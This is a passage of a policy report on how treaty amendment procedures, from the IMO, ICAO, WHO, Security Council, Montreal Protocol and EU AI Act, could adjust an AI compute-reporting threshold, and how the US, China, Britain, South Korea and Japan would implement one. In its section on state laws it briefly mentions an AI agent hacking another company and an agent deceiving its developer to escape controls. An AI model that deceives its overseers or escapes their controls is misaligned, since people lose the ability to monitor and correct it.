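The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, used to wait for states to accept each treaty amendment. Between 1966 and 1973, its members adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force. The IMO's conventions of the 1970s introduced tacit acceptance, under which an amendment binds every party that does not object by a deadline.

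MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, uses this procedure for its technical annexes:

1. The parties adopt an amendment in the IMO's environment committee by two thirds of those present and voting.
2. They then have at least ten months to object.
3. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up half of the world's merchant tonnage.
4. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party except those that objected or declared that they must first approve it expressly.

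Shipping companies became bound to report their fuel consumption without a new ratification. A committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted the rule in October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 March 2018. It covers ships of 5,000 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) and over. Since 2019 these ships have had to record how much of each fuel they burn, how far they sail and for how many hours. Within three months of each year's end, the company reports the totals to the state whose flag the ship flies, or to a private inspection firm acting for that state. The flag state checks the figures, issues a statement of compliance and passes the data to an IMO database.

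Fuel suppliers issue a delivery note each time a ship refuels, which gives the flag state a second record to check. A cloud company's bills could provide a similar record for chip-hours. Inspectors in foreign ports can ask to see the statement of compliance. The IMO cannot fine a shipping company, so any penalty comes from national law.

Tacit acceptance therefore avoids a second ratification but not national legislation. Some states have made this step quicker too. Since 2015, British ministers have been able to write shipping regulations that refer to an IMO text "as amended from time to time", so later changes can take effect in Britain without new regulations.

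If an AI treaty copied MARPOL's deadlines and its parties voted on 1 March 2029 to lower the reporting threshold from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁵, they could object until 1 January 2030, and the new threshold would bind them from 1 July 2030. Training a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about two weeks on the hypothetical developer's 100,000 chips, so the company could train more than 30 such models before it had to report one. The new threshold would apply in Britain on the same day only if British law referred to whatever threshold the treaty had in force.

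The drafters would also have to adapt the rule that lets the countries with the largest fleets block an amendment. If they replaced shipping tonnage with computing power, the United States could probably block any amendment alone, because by most estimates it hosts well over half of the world's AI computing power.

### The postponed vote on shipping emissions

Tacit acceptance speeds up only what happens after members vote to adopt a rule. The IMO's Net-Zero Framework would limit the greenhouse gases from ships' fuel and put a price on emissions. Members approved the draft in April 2025 and met that October to adopt it, but they voted 57 to 49 for a one-year delay proposed by Saudi Arabia. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (2026) lists the United States, Liberia and Panama among the framework's strong opponents.

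The extra year produced no agreement. In spring 2026 the committee let members propose further changes to the draft (MarineLink, *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework*, 2026). *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) described two blocs of similar size. The EU, Britain, Canada and Australia defended the emissions price, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted to reopen the talks.

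Five more days of negotiation in late November did not settle the differences, PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reported. On 4 December members postponed the decision a second time, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), and talks will continue in 2027. Observers quoted in Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026) expected the rules to enter into force in 2029 instead of 2027.

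The two-thirds requirement makes adoption difficult. The Maritime Executive puts support for the framework at 55 to 59 states. If 59 voted for it, 30 votes against would defeat it.

Opponents also challenged the procedure. In October 2025 the United States wanted the framework to require express acceptance, an option that MARPOL gives the committee. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations have since argued that compulsory payments fall outside the relevant annex. An AI treaty could face the same objection if its parties relied on a power to revise thresholds when imposing a fee or forbidding a release.

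Compute reporting has more in common with the fuel-reporting rule, which cost shipowners little and met far less resistance. Tacit acceptance might therefore work well for a reporting threshold but fail for a rule that stops companies from training models.

### Aviation standards and filed differences

ICAO's procedure is faster because a smaller body votes. Under Article 37 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, ICAO adopts standards on matters such as airworthiness and air traffic control. Article 90 requires two thirds of the Council to vote for a standard. The standard takes effect after at least three months, unless a majority of ICAO's 193 member states disapprove.

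Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard without permission if it finds compliance impracticable or considers different rules necessary. The state must notify ICAO of the difference, and must do so within 60 days if the Council has amended an existing standard.

ICAO has used this power to create a reporting duty for companies. In June 2018 the Council adopted a standard on carbon dioxide from international flights, and airlines had to start monitoring their emissions six months later, on 1 January 2019. An airline that emits more than 10,000 tonnes a year on these flights has an independent firm verify its emissions report, then sends the report to its own government, which passes the data to ICAO.

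Article 33 of the Chicago Convention could be a model for safety testing. The state where an aircraft is registered certifies that it is airworthy, and other states must recognise the certificate if the requirements behind it meet ICAO's minimum standards. An AI treaty could keep its test standard in an annex and oblige Britain and Japan to accept the results of American tests that met it. But governments do not always trust one another's certificates. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States, whose regulator had approved the design.

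Many governments also lack the means to apply the standards. ICAO audits whether each state has the laws, inspectors and procedures to supervise aviation, and the average score worldwide has been a little under 70 per cent in recent years. The score measures governments' capacity, not airlines' compliance. A state that filed no differences from the standards can still score poorly.

ICAO cannot fine a state or an airline, but other countries can restrict access to their markets. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator found that its Mexican counterpart did not meet ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023. An AI developer might likewise press its own government to hire competent testers if other countries would otherwise refuse its new models.

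### Health regulations that bind unless a state opts out

The World Health Organization (WHO) can adopt regulations on a short list of subjects, including measures against the international spread of disease. These regulations bind every member that does not reject them in time, though a member can also make reservations. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, contrasts this process with the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which requires ratification.

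Most of the International Health Regulations address governments, but a few clauses name private persons. The master of a ship arriving from abroad, for example, must give the port a declaration of health on board unless the country waives it. A similar clause could name developers, although dualist states would still need national law to enforce it.

The WHO's members adopted amendments on 1 June 2024, and its director-general formally notified governments on 19 September. Governments had ten months to reject the amendments, which took effect on 19 September 2025 for those that did not. A state that cannot adjust its own laws in time can declare this and take up to 12 more months.

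The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. HHS, the American health department, argued that they were vague and would give the WHO undue influence over domestic health policy. It also pointed out that if the United States had stayed silent, the amendments would have bound it even though it was leaving the WHO.

Ten other states rejected the amendments by the deadline. New Zealand, which had a later deadline, rejected them in March 2026. The Otago Daily Times' *Baffling back-out* counts five outright rejections (the United States, Italy, Israel, Argentina and New Zealand) and seven by countries that said they needed more time.

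The amendments still bound more than 180 states within a year of the notice, which few ordinary treaties achieve. The drawback is that different versions of the regulations now apply in different countries. If an AI treaty worked this way and the United States rejected a cut in the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, an American company training a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the Gulf state might have to report there but not at home.

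### Security Council resolutions

The UN Security Council can impose duties on all 193 UN members at once, because they agreed when they joined to carry out its decisions. It used this power in April 2004, when it adopted Resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. Every state must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against making, acquiring or using such weapons, and control the materials needed to build them.

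A company that sells laboratory equipment still only has to follow its own country's export law, and if that law has a gap, nobody can prosecute the company under the resolution.

States had six months to report to a Council committee on what they had done. Two years after the resolution, 129 of the UN's then 191 members had reported. By the early 2020s, all but about eight had sent at least one report. Reporting is weak evidence of enforcement, since a government can report old laws or mere plans. The committee's reviews have found continuing gaps, particularly in controls on biological materials. The committee can arrange help for a state that lacks lawyers or customs officers, but it cannot punish one that ignores its duties.

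The Council could in theory order every state to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and could later lower that threshold in a new resolution. The Gulf state would have to comply even if it had voted for neither resolution. But the Council would first have to find a threat to international peace, and that is harder to argue for an unreported training run than for terrorists with nerve gas.

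A resolution also needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. The United States warned against "global governance" of AI in September 2026, so an American veto is likely for now.

A veto can end monitoring as well. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions remained in force, but the panel closed a month later. An AI resolution should therefore set up its monitoring body without an expiry date, so that a permanent member could not close it by vetoing a renewal.

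### The Commission's power over the AI Act's threshold

The EU can change some binding rules without a new ratification or a national law. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission must amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does this by delegated act, a measure that supplements or changes non-essential parts of a law.

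The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The Parliament can block the act with a majority of all its members, and the Council with a qualified majority. If neither objects, the new threshold applies directly to developers in all 27 member states, and no government can opt out.

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the hypothetical developer's model would stay in the stricter class. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would no longer be presumed to belong there, though the Commission could still designate it. The Commission could not use this power to require a licence, because that would change an essential part of the law. The Parliament or the Council can revoke the power at any time.

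### Framework conventions, protocols and adjustments

States can also agree on general aims in a framework convention and add precise duties later in protocols. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits on specific chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. But a protocol is a separate treaty and binds only states that ratify it. The United States belongs to the UN's 1992 climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets under it. A state could likewise join the Council of Europe's AI convention but not ratify a protocol on frontier models added to it.

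The parties to the Montreal Protocol can "adjust" the timetable for chemicals it already covers without a new ratification. If necessary, they can do this by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries voting. An adjustment normally binds every party six months after formal notice, with no opt-out. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which countries must ratify. The parties adopted an amendment on certain refrigerant gases in October 2016, and the United States ratified it six years later.

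An AI treaty could divide its rules in the same way. The parties could adjust the compute threshold by vote, while a new duty, such as a ban on releasing models that fail a test, would need ratification.

The procedures differ in how far a threshold would age while states waited for it to take effect. The last column shows how much compute would by then give the capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the time of the decision or formal notice, if the requirement falls to a third each year:

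| Procedure | Shortest wait | A state's way out | Compute needed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO tacit acceptance | 16 months | Object | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| WHO amendment | 12 months from notice | Reject or make a reservation | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | 6 months from notice | Leave the treaty | 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| ICAO standard | 3 months | File a difference | 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
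| AI Act delegated act | 3 months | None for a single state | 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Security Council resolution | None | None, apart from a veto | 10²⁶ FLOP |

Only the AI Act's figure would then bind developers without any national law. Under the other procedures, a state that has to legislate first could take much longer to bind them.

### When a court refuses to enforce a later decision

Even a state that has put a treaty into national law might not apply the parties' later decisions. The leading American case concerns methyl bromide, a soil pesticide that damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted the treaty so that developed countries would stop producing and consuming the chemical by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical.

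For 2005 the parties accepted 8,942 tonnes of critical uses in the United States. They allowed up to 7,659 tonnes to be newly produced or imported, with the rest to come from existing stocks. In their decisions they also said that states should allow new production only where stocks were insufficient. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nevertheless authorised all 7,659 tonnes, although American stocks appeared to be at least as large as that year's critical uses. It also let farmers without a critical use draw on the stocks.

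In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the environmental group sue because the figures suggested that the EPA's rule would cause cancer in two to four of the group's nearly half a million members. But the court held that the treaty parties' decisions were not law that an American court could enforce.

The court reasoned that if the decisions were law, either Congress had handed lawmaking power to an international body, or the treaty could change without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. It avoided that constitutional problem by reading the decisions as political commitments. It also found that the decisions filled a gap instead of interpreting an unclear term, because the Protocol set no detailed conditions for critical uses. The court compared the decisions to a 45-mile-per-hour speed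 limit that the parties to a fuel-saving treaty later agree on, and said nobody would think American drivers had to obey it.

Congress had defined the Protocol in the Clean Air Act to include future adjustments, but both sides agreed that these decisions were not adjustments, so the D.C. Circuit did not have to decide whether Congress can accept adjustments in advance. Judge Edwards, who wrote separately, called the holding "precise and limited". After the 1997 adjustment, Congress passed a law requiring the EPA to follow the Protocol's methyl bromide timetable as it stood on 21 October 1998, which excluded any later tightening.

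Whether a change to an AI treaty's rules would bind American companies would depend largely on how Congress wrote the American statute. Suppose the statute referred to "the threshold in force under the treaty", and the parties then lowered that threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. An American company training a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would probably have to report, but it could argue in court that Congress had given away its power to make law.

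Congress could reduce that risk by letting an American agency set the threshold after considering the treaty's figure. The agency's rule would be American law, and courts could enforce it. But an agency under a hostile president could leave the old threshold in place. Other parties would then have to protest through the treaty's procedures, which they did not do in the methyl bromide case.

### Whether parliaments lose control

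Critics object that these procedures let diplomats and officials make binding rules that no parliament has approved. New Zealand's foreign minister, Winston Peters, said his party wanted decisions on health to stay with New Zealand and "not Geneva", according to the Otago Daily Times article *‘Humiliating’: Clark slams NZ for abstaining from pandemic vote*. India similarly questioned, during the debate on Resolution 1540, whether the 15 members of the Security Council should legislate for everyone else.

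Britain's handling of the health amendments gives the objection some support. In *International Health Regulations amendments*, Dalton (2025), a health minister, told Parliament that the government had already accepted the amendments after officials reviewed them, and she mentioned no vote. But the changes were modest. Britain already complied in all but three areas, and the remaining changes included naming an agency to coordinate its work under the regulations. Dalton also stressed that the WHO's emergency recommendations do not bind governments.

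An opt-out lets a parliament refuse a rule if it has enough time to decide. Seven states, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, rejected the health amendments because they first needed parliamentary approval, and they can withdraw the rejection once they have it. In 2022, the WHO's members gave parliaments less time by cutting the period for rejecting amendments from 18 months to ten, a change that grew out of American proposals.

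Opt-outs also weaken the rule, because a government that wanted to attract developers would have a reason to reject a lower compute threshold. The Montreal Protocol avoids this by allowing no opt-out from adjustments, but its parties can adjust only the controls on chemicals that national legislatures have already agreed to regulate.

An AI treaty could set similar limits in advance. It might let its parties move the reporting threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP by a two-thirds vote, but not by more than a factor of three in a year. A parliament ratifying the treaty would then know the lowest threshold its companies could face. Any threshold outside that range, and any new duty, would need an amendment and a new ratification.

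The range would last only about two years if the threshold started at 10²⁶ and the parties cut it to a third of its previous level each year to keep pace. A lower limit of 10²⁴ would make the range last about four years, but it would also let the parties extend the duty to many smaller companies without asking parliaments again.

That may be acceptable for a reporting duty, which requires some paperwork from a company, but it is harder to defend for a ban, since each reduction in the limit would make more companies' work illegal. The 2025 MIRI draft goes furthest, because the head of its technical body could lower the limit on training at once, before any government voted.

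## How each route would work in the main jurisdictions

Each country's constitution determines how much its legislature must do before a treaty binds a company. South Korea could adopt a treaty's compute threshold by presidential decree, while Britain would need an Act of Parliament. The United States can join an agreement in several ways, which differ in how many votes they need and in what they let the government require of developers.

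### How the United States can join an agreement

The US Constitution lets the president make treaties with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The midterm elections gave Democrats a 56–44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every senator voted and every Democrat supported an AI treaty, it would still need 11 Republican votes.

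Congress can instead approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law, which makes it a congressional-executive agreement. The United States approved the USMCA, its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, this way in 2020. Simple majorities in both chambers are enough, although opponents in the Senate can usually prevent a vote unless 60 senators vote to end debate. At that threshold, an AI agreement would need four Republican senators instead of the 11 needed for a treaty. The same bill could impose the duties on developers, which would avoid a gap like the 18 months between American ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the act that implemented it.

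The president can also conclude a sole executive agreement without a vote in either chamber of Congress. The United States and Iran ended the hostage crisis with one in 1981. Dames & Moore, an American engineering firm, was suing over unpaid bills for work in Iran, and the Supreme Court let the president send such claims to a tribunal in The Hague, partly because Congress had long accepted presidents settling claims against foreign governments. Presidents have no similar tradition of using agreements to make companies file reports, so a sole executive agreement on AI would need a statute to support it.

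Sometimes the statute needed to carry out an agreement already exists. In 2013 the Obama administration joined the Minamata Convention on mercury without asking Congress, because it considered existing American law sufficient. If Congress passed a law on compute reporting for purely domestic reasons, a later president could join a matching international agreement in the same way.

### Medellín and the promise to comply

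In 1993 José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the police to tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified, but they didn't. Mexico sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that American courts had to reconsider the convictions and sentences of Medellín and 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply, but the Texas courts refused.

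The US Supreme Court sided with Texas in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions in cases to which it is a party. The majority read this as a promise that the government would act, so the ICJ's judgment was not law that American courts had to enforce. The president could not turn it into law by memorandum, because only Congress could do that. Justice Breyer, dissenting, objected that treaties seldom contain the language about domestic effect that the majority was looking for. Texas executed Medellín that August, although the ICJ's judgment still bound the United States internationally.

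American courts would probably read "undertakes to require" in an AI treaty the same way. A president who supported the treaty could not, acting alone, impose its duties on developers unless some other statute gave the president that power. An international body's order to pause a training run would also have no force in an American court without legislation.

### What Congress can enact

Congress has sometimes relied on a treaty to pass a law it might otherwise have lacked the power to make. In 1913 it restricted the hunting of migratory birds, and two federal courts held that only the states could regulate it. The United States then concluded a bird treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop Ray Holland, a federal game warden, from enforcing that law. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld both the treaty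 and the law.

Congress probably doesn't need to rely on *Holland* for AI, because it can regulate interstate and foreign commerce, and the large developers sell across state and national borders. The case would matter more for a company that trained a model only for its own use in one state.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) suggests that such a law should say clearly if it covers purely local conduct. Carol Anne Bond repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her best friend, who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The friend burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. Six justices held that the act didn't cover a purely local crime because Congress had not clearly said so, and they left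 *Holland* in place. The other three would have held the prosecution unconstitutional.

An AI statute should expressly cover models that a company never sells, even though a large training run is not a local crime.

Treaties and statutes must also comply with the US Constitution. Ramsey gives the example of a treaty that grants a title of nobility, which would not become American law because the Constitution forbids such titles. AI rules are more likely to conflict with free speech protections. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated content such as hate speech. A requirement to report compute would be easier to defend than one to publish views on catastrophic risk, because a compute figure is a plain fact.

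### What a treaty does to state law

Treaties and federal statutes override state laws and state constitutions. Ramsey explains that the Constitution gives treaties and federal statutes equal rank, so when the two conflict, modern courts apply the later one. A new Congress could therefore release developers from a directly applicable treaty duty by passing a contrary law, although the United States would then breach the treaty.

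A treaty need not displace stricter state laws. If it required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP and described this as a minimum requirement, California could still require them above 10²⁵. The drafters should make this explicit, because American courts have sometimes struck down state laws on weaker grounds than a conflict with a treaty. In 1999 California required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and heirs. Meanwhile, President Clinton agreed with Germany on a fund for claims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the Californian law by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's approach, although the agreement did not expressly override state laws.

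A president hostile to state AI laws could try the same argument after making an AI agreement with another government. *Medellín* weakens that argument, because the Court there described its earlier rulings on executive agreements as based on the settlement of claims.

### American duties in force

The federal government briefly had a compute-reporting rule. President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government collect information from industry. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of safety tests, and companies had to report very large computing clusters. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalised them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If the Defense Production Act remained in force, a future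 president could issue a similar order without Congress, but the next president could revoke it, also without Congress.

California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments that states to what extent outside evaluators took part.

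The law firm Davis Polk reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties closely follow California's. The Act also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Companies must list their owners, offices and contacts in the statement and renew it every two years.

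By early June 2026, Illinois had passed SB 315, a third state law of this kind. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists it with the California and New York laws as a closely related statute but doesn't give its threshold or start date.

The Californian and New York laws use compute to decide which developers they cover, but neither requires developers to report how much they used. A large developer would have to publish its risk framework but could keep secret whether its model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP or ten times as much. Neither law prescribes specific tests. A large developer describes its own approach to testing, and the state can penalise it for not following it.

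Both laws also define incidents narrowly. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. But if an AI agent hacks another company and nobody is hurt, the attack normally counts only if it causes more than $1 billion in damage. It can also count if the agent deceived its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might not have met either condition, although OpenAI reportedly notified the EU of it under the AI Act.

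State law could still give an international standard some force without a treaty. Large developers in both states must explain how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks. If a developer wrote an international testing standard into its framework and then skipped the tests, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty. The developer could avoid that risk by not adopting the standard, or by publishing a revised framework and giving a reason for the change.

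### Federal bills and the fight over state laws

Congress could pass a law that overrides (pre-empts) state AI rules, but it has so far declined to do so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Trump administration then tried to discourage state laws by other means. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that a bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a Utah House committee without dissent but died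 in the Senate.

In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it, so the pressure had some effect even without a federal statute.

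The main federal bill on frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 after publishing a much broader draft in June. According to the summary from Trahan's office, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and has three levels of duties. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Those that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months and have revenue above $50 million must also register with the Commerce Department, publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. Developers with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue must hire a licensed verification organisation with continuous access to their records.

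The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a fresh finding. A final order would stop the hypothetical 87-day run for about as long as the run was due to take. The penalty for violating an order could be $10 million a day.

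| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Stricter duties from | $500 million revenue | $500 million revenue | $1 billion AI spending and $50 million revenue |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Commerce Department |
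| Outside audit | Company describes its own approach | Company describes its own approach | Yearly for large developers |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Not enacted |

The bill would implement an AI treaty better than the state laws would, because it creates a federal regulator and gives outside verifiers access to unredacted records. But the summary mentions no duty to report training compute. It also says the Commerce Department may raise the thresholds, but mentions no power to lower them. If the parties to a treaty cut the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, Congress would probably have to amend the act.

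Trahan and Obernolte disagree about how far their proposal should override state laws. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits or incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that would let stricter state laws remain in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes.

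Under the July version, California could not carry out the duties of an AI treaty that the United States had refused to join, but under Trahan's version it could. Matt Schruers, who heads an association of technology companies, argues that businesses need one national standard because conflicting state rules hit small firms hardest. In reply, Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill the White House opposed, criticises a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "[t]hree years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His point also applies to a treaty, since the United States could spend years negotiating one while a freeze kept states from testing their own rules.

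Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. As of 2 December, Congress had not passed comprehensive AI legislation. Any bills it hasn't passed lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Even in the new Congress, Democrats lack the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto alone.

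### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring models during training and use, an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, and none of its layers involves reporting training compute.

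Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government examines its wording. The signatories "believe each company should" adopt the four layers, and the official says a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should" because nobody could prove a breach. The companies use "will" only at the end, when they promise to meet regularly and establish standards.

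The accord isn't an international agreement, because no other government signed it, and it can't override state law. It could still help a future treaty if the companies' meetings produced a common test standard that governments later made compulsory. The US Federal Trade Commission can already enforce corporate promises in a limited way, by acting against companies that deceive customers. A developer that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned could face a case.

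### China

China's constitution specifies who concludes treaties but has no general rule on their place in national law. The State Council, China's cabinet, negotiates treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies the important ones. The Foreign Relations Law, in force since July 2023, requires the state to carry out treaties in good faith and without harming sovereignty, national security or the public interest. It doesn't specify whether courts should apply treaties.

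Whether Chinese courts apply a treaty directly depends on its subject. They apply the UN sales convention directly to contracts between Chinese and foreign companies. But in 2002 the Supreme People's Court told judges to decide trade disputes with the government under Chinese law instead of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements themselves. A duty to report to a regulator looks more like the second case, so an AI treaty would almost certainly need Chinese legislation or regulations.

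Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration before offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The accompanying standard focuses more on whether the model gives answers such as calls to overthrow the state than on whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

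These rules don't contain a compute threshold. They also exempt models not offered to the public in China, so they would not reveal a large training run before release. The State Council could add both duties by regulation, and the legislature would be unlikely to resist. It issued rules on controlled chemicals in December 1995, more than a year before China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. China could therefore write a treaty into national law faster than most democracies, but other governments would still want to verify that officials enforced it against Chinese companies.

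### Britain

British courts apply dualism strictly. The International Tin Council, a body governments had created by treaty to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, owing banks and brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued its member states, including Britain. In 1989 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the treaty gave the creditors no rights in an English court because Parliament had not enacted it. For the same reason, a regulator could not fine a developer for breaching an AI treaty that Parliament had not enacted.

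Parliament has little control over the treaty itself, and its main power is over the law that implements it. Under a 2010 act, ministers normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against the treaty, and can repeat the vote indefinitely, but neither chamber has to debate the text.

No British statute requires developers to report training compute or submit models for safety tests. The AI Security Institute has staff who can test models, but Parliament would have to give it or another authority the power to demand access and impose fines. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

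### South Korea and Japan

Article 6 of South Korea's constitution gives properly concluded and published treaties the same effect as domestic laws. The National Assembly must first consent to treaties that concern legislation or impose a heavy financial burden. In 2005 the Supreme Court struck down a provincial ordinance favouring local produce in school meals because the ordinance conflicted with WTO rules. In 2009 it held that a company could not rely on WTO rules to challenge an anti-dumping duty, so a treaty's equal rank with domestic law does not guarantee that companies or individuals can use it in court.

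South Korea matters mainly for its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. Developers of systems above a compute threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and submit the results to the science ministry. A presidential decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and adds other criteria. The act also covers foreign companies whose work affects Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a local representative.

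If the parties to a treaty lowered their threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, the South Korean government could follow by amending the decree. It would still need the National Assembly to require developers to announce training runs in advance and to introduce serious penalties. The maximum fine under the act is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

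Japan's constitution requires the country to observe treaties faithfully, and lawyers generally rank treaties above statutes but below the constitution. The cabinet needs approval from the Diet, Japan's parliament, for treaties that require new laws or spending. Japan usually passes the necessary laws before ratifying. After a cult killed people on the Tokyo subway with sarin in March 1995, the Diet passed a chemical weapons law within weeks, and Japan ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention that September.

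Japan's AI law, in full effect since September 2025, mainly promotes AI research and use. It requires companies to cooperate with government measures and lets the government investigate misuse and give guidance, but it has no penalties or compute threshold. Ministers could publicly name a company that ignored them, which may put pressure on companies in Japan, particularly domestic ones. They would need a new statute to fine the hypothetical American developer.

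### France and the Netherlands

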